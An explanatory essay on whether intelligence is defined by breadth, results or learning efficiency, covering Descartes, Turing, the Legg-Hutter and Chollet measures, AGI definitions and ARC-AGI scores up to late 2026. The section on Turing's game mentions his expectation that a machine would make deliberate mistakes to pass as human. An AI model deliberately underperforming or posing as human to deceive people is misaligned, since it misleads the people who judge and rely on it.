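# Narrow and General Intelligence: Is Intelligence Defined by Breadth or by Results, and Is the Human Advantage Shrinking?

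## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Narrow intelligence is being good at one kind of task, and general intelligence is being able to handle many kinds. Philosophers and psychologists argued about the distinction before there were computers. It became a public question when machines began to beat people at tasks that had seemed to need intelligence, because many people replied that a machine that does only one thing is not intelligent the way a person is.

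The usual example is a chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, counts this as an early case of superhuman performance on a single task. An ordinary adult who knows little more than how the pieces move loses every game to such an engine, but can cook, follow a film, notice that a friend is upset and fill in a tax form, none of which the engine can do.

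We have enough facts about both, but deciding which of the two is more intelligent requires a standard, and the obvious standards give opposite answers.

### Breadth, strength and learning

Breadth, or generality, is how wide a range of tasks someone or something can handle. Strength, or capability, is how difficult those tasks are. A watchmaker who can repair an antique movement but can't change a tyre has a lot of strength and little breadth. Someone has breadth but little strength if, like many caretakers, they can unblock drains, hang doors and rewire plugs, but none of them expertly. Machines vary in the same two ways. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser contrasted pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

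Being able to do a task is also different from being able to learn it. Suppose two cooks make equally good omelettes, but one practised for five years and the other watched somebody once. A judge who tastes only the omelettes cannot tell which cook would adapt better to an unfamiliar kitchen. The chess engine is an extreme case, because its programmers did the preparing and it cannot learn draughts from a description of the rules, which the adult could do in ten minutes.

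Researchers have formally defined intelligence by both results and breadth. Some definitions are based on the goals a system achieves, and others on how little experience it needs to learn a skill.

### The argument from human generality

People who hold that human intelligence differs in kind from a machine's tend to rely on an argument with three parts, though they seldom pull the parts apart:

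1. Intelligence consists in breadth.
2. People have breadth and machines lack it.
3. Therefore a machine's win in a single domain leaves the human advantage intact.

The human advantage here means whatever people can do, or learn to do, better than existing machines.

The definition of intelligence in the argument's opening line does very little to support its conclusion. Someone can deny that intelligence consists in breadth, hold that it is a matter of results, and grant that the chess engine has plenty of it. They can still accept that people may be broader than machines and that Kasparov's defeat took no work away from plumbers. Who can do what is a practical matter, and it stays the same whichever ability we call "intelligence".

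Someone else can accept the definition but deny that breadth separates people from machines. They might argue that machines now have breadth, since a single language model can draft a contract, find a bug and explain the French Revolution. Or they might argue that people lack it, because human minds are collections of abilities suited to human circumstances and seem general only because those are the circumstances people meet. On either view, only a machine that can do many things could reduce the human advantage, so a win at chess alone does not.

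The conclusion can also be false when both premises are true. Breadth is a property of one system, but the human advantage is a comparison between people and all existing machines. If there were a separate narrow machine for every job that people now do, none of the machines would be intelligent by the breadth standard, yet people would have little left that they do better. A defender can answer that new jobs keep appearing for which nobody has built a machine, and that people would learn them first. That may well be right, but it is a claim about learning, and the argument as it stands is only about breadth.

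### Descartes' two tests

René Descartes gave an early version of the argument in part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He thought that animals and the human body were machines, so he needed to explain why a person was something more. He wrote that if someone built machines that looked like us and copied our actions as closely as possible, there would still be two sure ways to tell that they were not real people.

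Language was one of Descartes's tests for reason. He could imagine a machine that uttered words in response to what someone did to it, such as crying out when touched in a certain place, but not one that could arrange its words to give a sensible answer to anything anybody said, as "the dullest of men" can do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that he took the generality of human speech as the evidence of reason, because no fixed mechanical disposition seemed able to account for it.

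His other test is action. Descartes allowed that machines might do many things as well as people or better, but he thought they would fail at others, which would show that they acted from the arrangement of their parts and not from understanding. Reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation. A machine's organs need a special adaptation for each action, and he thought that no machine could in practice contain enough organs for all the occasions of life. He applied the same reasoning to animals that outdo people at some task, comparing them to a clock made of wheels and springs, which keeps time better than we can but has no mind.

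Descartes' argument is the modern one, with a clock as the example instead of a chess engine. It depends on his assumption that a machine needs a separate organ for each kind of action, so a machine with broad abilities would need an impossible number of parts. If a single mechanism could serve for many kinds of action, this reasoning would fail.

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that large language models appear to do what Descartes declared inconceivable. This bears on his language test but leaves his action test open, since answering anything in words is much less than coping with every situation in life.

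### Turing's imitation game

Three centuries later, the British mathematician Alan Turing also proposed judging machines by conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports archival evidence that he knew of Descartes' language test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In the version most people now use, the interrogator questions one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

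Turing's sample questions for the imitation game ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, spends thirty seconds on the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, and finds a checkmate. Turing pointed out that questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour, so a machine needs broad ability to do well in the game. Ability beyond the human level doesn't help. Fast, perfect arithmetic would reveal the machine, and Turing expected a well-programmed one to make mistakes on purpose.

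Turing did not offer the imitation game as a definition of thinking. In 1952 he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". According to the entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, doing well in the game is enough to show thinking but is not required for it. A chess engine's inability to converse therefore does not show that it lacks intelligence.

Turing also had a reply to the point about organs, although he did not address it to Descartes. He listed having "as much diversity of behaviour as a man" among the things people said machines could not do. He thought they had generalised from the machines they knew, each of which served one limited purpose. Digital computers are universal, meaning that one with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, can do the work of any other, so nobody has to build a new machine for each job. Turing concluded that a machine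 lacks diversity of behaviour only because it lacks storage.

But somebody still has to supply a program for each job, and a universal computer running a chess program is about as narrow as Descartes' clock. Turing estimated that, at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could play the imitation game. So he, too, looked to learning for breadth, and suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it.

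Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. His prediction was about 25 years early. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants talk with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then choose which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar outcome in Finnish, where judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

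These results are less clear evidence about breadth. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, and GPT-4o, a language model that could write essays and code. Participants took ELIZA for the human 23 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 21 per cent. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, but the two scored almost the same in the five-minute game.

### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and benchmarks

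Turing was unsure whether to start by teaching a machine something abstract, like chess, or by giving it sense organs and teaching it English as one teaches a child. He thought people should try both. Work on chess and similar games led to narrow systems, while work on language led to general-purpose models, though by a method he did not describe.

A narrow system performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. The tasks a narrow system performs can still be complex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems, although driving through a city takes a great deal of seeing and predicting.

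A general-purpose model is one trained AI model that people use for many unrelated tasks. Most of those in the news are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that a company builds around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The report also counts programs that predict the structures of many kinds of biological molecule as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt them to various jobs. Other people would call those programs narrow. The line between narrow and general-purpose depends on how one counts tasks, and there is no agreed way to count them.

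Language models also complicate the old contrast between narrow and general intelligence, because predicting the next word is a single task, just as choosing a chess move is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this task is special because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models draw reasonable inferences across many of the domains in which people reason, such as causes, other people's aims and numbers, and that no AI system without extensive training on language does so. He admits that this notion of generality, which measures breadth against the subjects people happen to think about, is largely human-centred.

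A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Unlike Turing's game, it produces a number, and it usually compares machines with each other rather than with a person. It measures what a system can do when tested, but unless its designers take special care, it reveals little about how the system acquired that ability.

### The shifting meaning of AGI

The term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, began as a contrast with narrow systems. In the 1990s, when AI was out of favour, a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines used it to describe their goal. They cared about generality, and one of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that the human level was an arbitrary point.

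Later definitions added other criteria. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) discusses, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition judges systems by their results and also requires them to work independently. Google DeepMind's definition, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, refers to most cognitive tasks, so it isn't tied to paid work. Surveys of experts have often used the term "high-level machine intelligence", meaning the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at everything.

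The confusion affects public claims about whether AGI has arrived. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize, a foundation whose benchmark tests how a system copes with unfamiliar environments, wrote on the same day that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, although it had just recorded a new best score for the model. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with the early language models. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, thinks it has not come yet, because a truly intelligent system would learn much better from far less reading.

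All of these people could accept every one of Astra's scores and still disagree. The same thing happened in 2023, when a research team wrote that it saw "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Differences in definition also explain much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

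Ordinary usage of the word "intelligence" is too imprecise to settle whether breadth or results define it. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) uses an approach from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when a scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one, we should judge the replacement by whether it stays close enough to the old use, is exact and simple, and helps people discover things, rather than by whether it is correct. His example was "fish", which included whales until zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. Anyone who wants to include chess engines in "intelligence", or exclude them, needs to give the same kind of reason.

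## Intelligence measured by goals achieved

One reason to call a chess engine intelligent is that it wins. On the outcome view, the intelligence of an agent (anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program) is its ability to reach its goals, so we measure it by what the agent achieves. We can apply this standard to a machine that works nothing like a brain, without first settling whether the machine understands anything. The standard also fits what people have practical reason to care about. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and a firm that loses its customers to a machine is worse off regardless of how the machine works.

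Judging intelligence by whether an agent achieves its goal in a single situation would count luck as intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by answering "yes" and forfeits it by answering "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted to measure an agent's average performance over many situations, so that one lucky result has little effect on its score.

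### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who now also works there, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. They condensed these into one phrase, "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned each part of the phrase into mathematics.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns the reward differs between environments. Animal trainers use rewards in much the same way, giving a dog biscuits until it learns a trick they can't explain to it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the player keeps them by correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are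 fair, the best plan is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

The agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, described as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.
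- μ (mu) is one environment. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaging over chance events. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, but a long string of random digits almost never has a description much shorter than itself.
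- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter had to weight the environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and infinitely many equal weights have no finite total. They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, followed by 58, but no examiner would accept 58. When simple environments have the most weight, agents that reason as the examiner does tend to score well.

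An environment's complexity doesn't determine how difficult it is. An environment might take a very long program to describe and still give the maximum reward for any behavior, even if the agent does nothing.

### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs were one, two and three bits long. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist does perfectly in C and earns nothing in A or B, while a generalist earns 0.4 in all three.

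| | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Specialist's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, a specialist, a very low score. It earns a very high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. They rank it below a rudimentary learning program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and nine times out of ten picks the action that has earned the highest reward.

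The best-developed version of the outcome view therefore gives the same result for the chess engine as the breadth view. It scores an agent across a range of environments, but breadth raises the score only as far as it brings in reward. Suppose a third agent earns 0.8 in A and nothing in B or C. Its score is 0.4, which is higher than the generalist's 0.35, although it earns reward in only one environment.

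Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score near the top. People should spot the pattern in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and other computable environments may not provide anything similar. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people on this measure, and thought it would take experiments to find out. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more likely. It then revises those probabilities as evidence comes in and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

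### Choosing the weights

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised universal computer of the kind Turing described, and there are infinitely many such machines. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter. Switching machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest program for anything.

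But a few bits can reverse a ranking. On a second reference machine, A might need three bits and C one. The weights of A and C would then swap, so the specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist would still score 0.35, though neither agent has changed. With these rewards, the specialist leads whenever C has more than 40 per cent of the total weight.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to identify the simplest one.

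In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem can get. They constructed a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that runs normally while an agent keeps to some chosen behaviour, but stops all rewards for ever the first time the agent does anything else. On such a machine the chosen behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and it can be anything a computer could carry out, including doing nothing. AIXI can also score near the minimum if almost all the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first move forfeits all reward and any other first move secures full reward for ever. Leike and Hutter concluded that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

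An obvious defence is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should be considered unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to work it out from how long a program each universal machine needs to imitate each of the others, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The formula therefore doesn't rank agents until somebody picks a reference machine, and anyone who relies on the ranking has to defend that choice.

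The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but they object to giving simpler environments any extra weight. They know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they add that people differ enormously in what they mean by "simple". They also describe two criteria from decision theory that don't require weighting the environments. Maximin ranks options by their worst result, and minimax regret ranks them by their largest shortfall from the best result available in the same circumstances.

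Dominitz and Manski discuss these criteria as ways of choosing actions, but we can also use them to compare the specialist and the generalist. Maximin ranks the generalist higher because its worst result is 0.4 and the specialist's is 0. Minimax regret ranks the specialist higher if these two are the only options, because the specialist falls short of the generalist by 0.4 in A and B, while the generalist falls short by 0.6 in C. So we can avoid choosing weights, but we then have to choose a criterion, and that choice also determines which one ranks higher.

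One argument partly supports giving simpler environments more weight. If infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, all but a few must have very little each. Only finitely many environments have short programs, so nearly all the complex ones must have tiny weights under any scheme, whether or not the real world is simple. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with every bit, or show which of the environments that people actually meet should have more weight.

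Equal weights would not help even if they were possible. The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that all search methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems don't apply to a measure with uneven weights. They are right, but the measure then depends on those disputed weights to tell agents apart.

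### A score nobody can compute

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no set of checks anyone can carry out would confirm this. If they had defined randomness as passing certain checks, somebody could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all.

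Legg and Hutter suggest a practical test that generates environments at random, runs the agent in each one and weights its results by program length. They would replace K with a computable measure of complexity that also takes running time into account. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, had already used such a measure to grade letter puzzles by difficulty. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and harder ones reach 14. His test gave plausible results when people took it, but the test-taker only has to predict, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted to test agents that act.

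They deliberately left computing resources out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Learning speed does affect the score, because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. But an agent can also score well because its designers built the skill in. The AI researcher François Chollet objects to outcome measures because developers can produce skill by supplying data or ready-made knowledge.

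### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a measure based on a single result. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one the agent got. Dividing that count by the total number of outcomes shows how small a target the agent hit. The score, in bits, is the number of times one must halve the full set of outcomes to get down to a target of that size. If a wedding planner has 1,024 possible seating plans and finds the best one, the target is 1/1,024 of the possibilities and the planner has shown 10 bits of optimization power. The 32nd-best plan would be worth 5 bits.

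MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) also uses the name "optimization power" for Legg and Hutter's concept. The two measures have a similar weakness, because the number of bits depends on what would have happened without the agent, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls a default distribution. For example, a gardener scores few bits for roses that would have bloomed anyway. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the exact number for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

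Readers raised other problems in their comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. One imagined a fool who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account. He can now get far more of what he wants than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another reader compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million ones and zeros. In one, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the string must be a music file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although producing the song seems to take much more intelligence.

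Yudkowsky replied that the string of identical digits seems easy only because we immediately see the short program that produces it. It would be the harder task for someone who guessed at random and learned only whether each guess was right. He is right, but this means that bits measure the size of the target, not the thought needed to hit it.

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", so bits in a single domain are not enough. This excludes Deep Blue, as well as bees and beavers, since neither animal can build both hives and dams. Evolution produced both, so it does work across domains, but it needed millions of trials and is too inefficient to count as highly intelligent. Yudkowsky suggested dividing an agent's optimization power by the resources it uses. This solves the problem of the fool, provided that we count the bank balance as a resource.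 But it also makes Legg and Hutter's rat more intelligent than a person, because the rat gets the same results with a smaller brain, and Legg and Hutter rejected that conclusion.

### Definitions of AGI by results

OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like the Legg-Hutter measure, this definition counts results over a range of tasks, but a task's importance depends on what people pay for it. It doesn't require choosing a reference machine, and economists already collect much of the data.

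They would still have to decide what "most" means. In an economy of 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 a year each and 40 accountants who earn $60,000, a machine that outperforms all the accountants and none of the cleaners would cover 40 per cent of the jobs but two-thirds of the wages. It would therefore qualify as AGI only if "most" is measured by wages rather than jobs. Neither measure counts looking after one's own children, because it is unpaid. The plural "systems" also leaves it unclear whether one system has to do all the work or whether a collection of narrow ones would qualify.

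Prices also change as machines improve. Observatories and engineering firms once employed people to do arithmetic all day. That job disappeared when machines could do it for almost nothing, so superhuman arithmetic now does little to help a machine meet the definition. OpenAI has also used a looser wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" without defining "smarter".

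*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg-Hutter measure to describe a continuum of intelligence with AIXI at the far end. It places AGI at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. The report illustrates this level with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo is not ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain.

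Genewein and colleagues call their use of the score "not literal". They accept that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for AI systems in the real world, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. They suggest that anyone who finds the full set of tasks too broad could limit it to tasks that interest humans now or might in the future, or give those tasks more weight. Either change would make the measure more relevant to people, but would also bring back the human-centred standard that Legg and Hutter tried to avoid.

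When the measure is used this loosely, it no longer has to be computable. It supports the claim that a sufficiently general learner eventually overtakes the specialists as the range of tasks widens. But it also depends on the assumption that all systems belong on a single scale, which some researchers deny. Genewein and colleagues set the levels for AGI and ASI by comparison with what people can do, not by the formula.

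## Intelligence measured by how efficiently new skills are learned

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that a skill is only a product of this ability. In his view, measuring a machine's intelligence means considering how much knowledge and practice went into its skill, as well as how good the skill is. If we judged only by results, a chess program would get the same credit whether it learned the game or its programmers worked everything out beforehand.

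### How developers buy skill

Chollet describes two ways developers can "buy" skill for a machine. One is to put the knowledge in themselves. In the 1960s, for example, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that the developer of such a program does the intelligent part by working out how to solve the puzzles, and that the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

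Developers can also add training data. A program could store a list of video game situations, each with a good move beside it, and respond to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one on the list. This program could hardly generalise, but with a long enough list it could play well, and a computer can supply game situations without limit. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years of practice. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

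Chollet argues that skill at chess is good evidence that a person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays well must have learned to, and whatever allowed them to learn chess would have allowed them to learn many other things. The same skill is poor evidence about a machine that acquired it in some other way. This is his reply to AI researchers who sometimes complain that critics seem to count playing chess as intelligent only until a machine does it.

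### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, Chollet's formula for a learner's score on one task is:

score = generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The learner's intelligence is the average of its scores over a range of tasks.

- Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the learner could get from its training examples alone.
- Prior knowledge is the relevant information that the learner has before it starts.
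- Experience is the relevant new information that it takes in while learning.

Suppose a task has a difficulty of 8 and two learners each start with 2 units of prior knowledge. The first needs 2 units of experience to reach the required standard, so it scores 8 ÷ (2 + 2) = 2. The second needs 78 units, so it scores 8 ÷ (2 + 78) = 0.1. Both end up equally good at the task, but by this measure the first is twenty times as intelligent as the second.

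The units in this example are invented. The full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's does. Chollet starts with the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of that program someone would still have to write if they already had the untrained learner and the shortest program that gets all the training examples right. Prior knowledge is the fraction that the untrained learner already supplies. Experience adds up how much each step of training reduces the part still missing. The formula also weights each task by how much people value it, and lowers a learner's score if it reaches the standard only some of the time.

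Under Chollet's measure, a task counts as difficult, and solving it earns credit, only when the simplest pattern in the training examples isn't enough. In one of his examples, a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". A very short rule, that everything above zero is true, fits both points but fails on the test point at −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, rewards agents for betting on simple patterns.

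Legg and Hutter's measure gives a chess engine a low score because the engine fails at nearly everything except chess. Chollet's formula gives it a score near zero even for chess, because the engine starts out with what it needs to play and has almost nothing left to learn.

Chollet's measure has some of the same problems as Legg and Hutter's. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and whoever uses it has to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet accepts that this choice is subjective. He proposes using tasks that matter to people and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every possible agent on one absolute scale.

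He doesn't offer the formula as the one true definition of intelligence either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that learning efficiently is all people mean by the word, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems right. An eighty-year-old judge may be slow to learn how a new phone works and still understand a contract better than anyone else in the building, and most people would call that intelligence too.

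### The ARC-AGI tests

Since nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet made a test that tries to hold prior knowledge and practice roughly equal for everyone. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019 with 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair is a changed version of the first. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer from scratch and choosing its size. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to find the shape that appears most often. Solvers get three tries and no credit for a nearly right answer.

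The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: objects hold together and continue to exist, some things pursue goals, small groups can be counted, and shapes have an inside and an outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not solve them in advance and program in the answers.

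ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same kind of grid, but its rules have several steps or interact with each other. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

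ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person takes by the number the machine takes and squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine gets (10 ÷ 20)², or 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first. ARC Prize stops the machine once it has used five times as many actions as the person, so any level it finishes is worth at least 4 per cent. An unfinished level is worth nothing.

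### The scores so far

Machines made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next few years, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that scores stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. The best entry in that year's competition reached 53.5 per cent by continuing to train on each puzzle's examples during the test. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, also did well in December 2024. The best models now score 98.5 per cent.

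ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI models for about a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent, while people averaged 60 per cent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* compares this cost with the $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize paid people, plus an attendance fee. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November.

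Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months. At its release, four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, although people had solved every game. The table shows the main results since then. The adapted setup lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
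| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which says the run cost more than $10,000. The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores. Testing cost about $26,000 on the standard setup and $19,000 on the adapted one. ARC Prize's running list of results includes the November scores on the adapted setup. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported the November scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

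### Why the setup changes the score

A language model plays a game through software that developers call a harness. The harness shows the model each new grid, sends its moves to the game and controls what information the model keeps for the next turn. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down and deletes the rest of its reasoning after each move.

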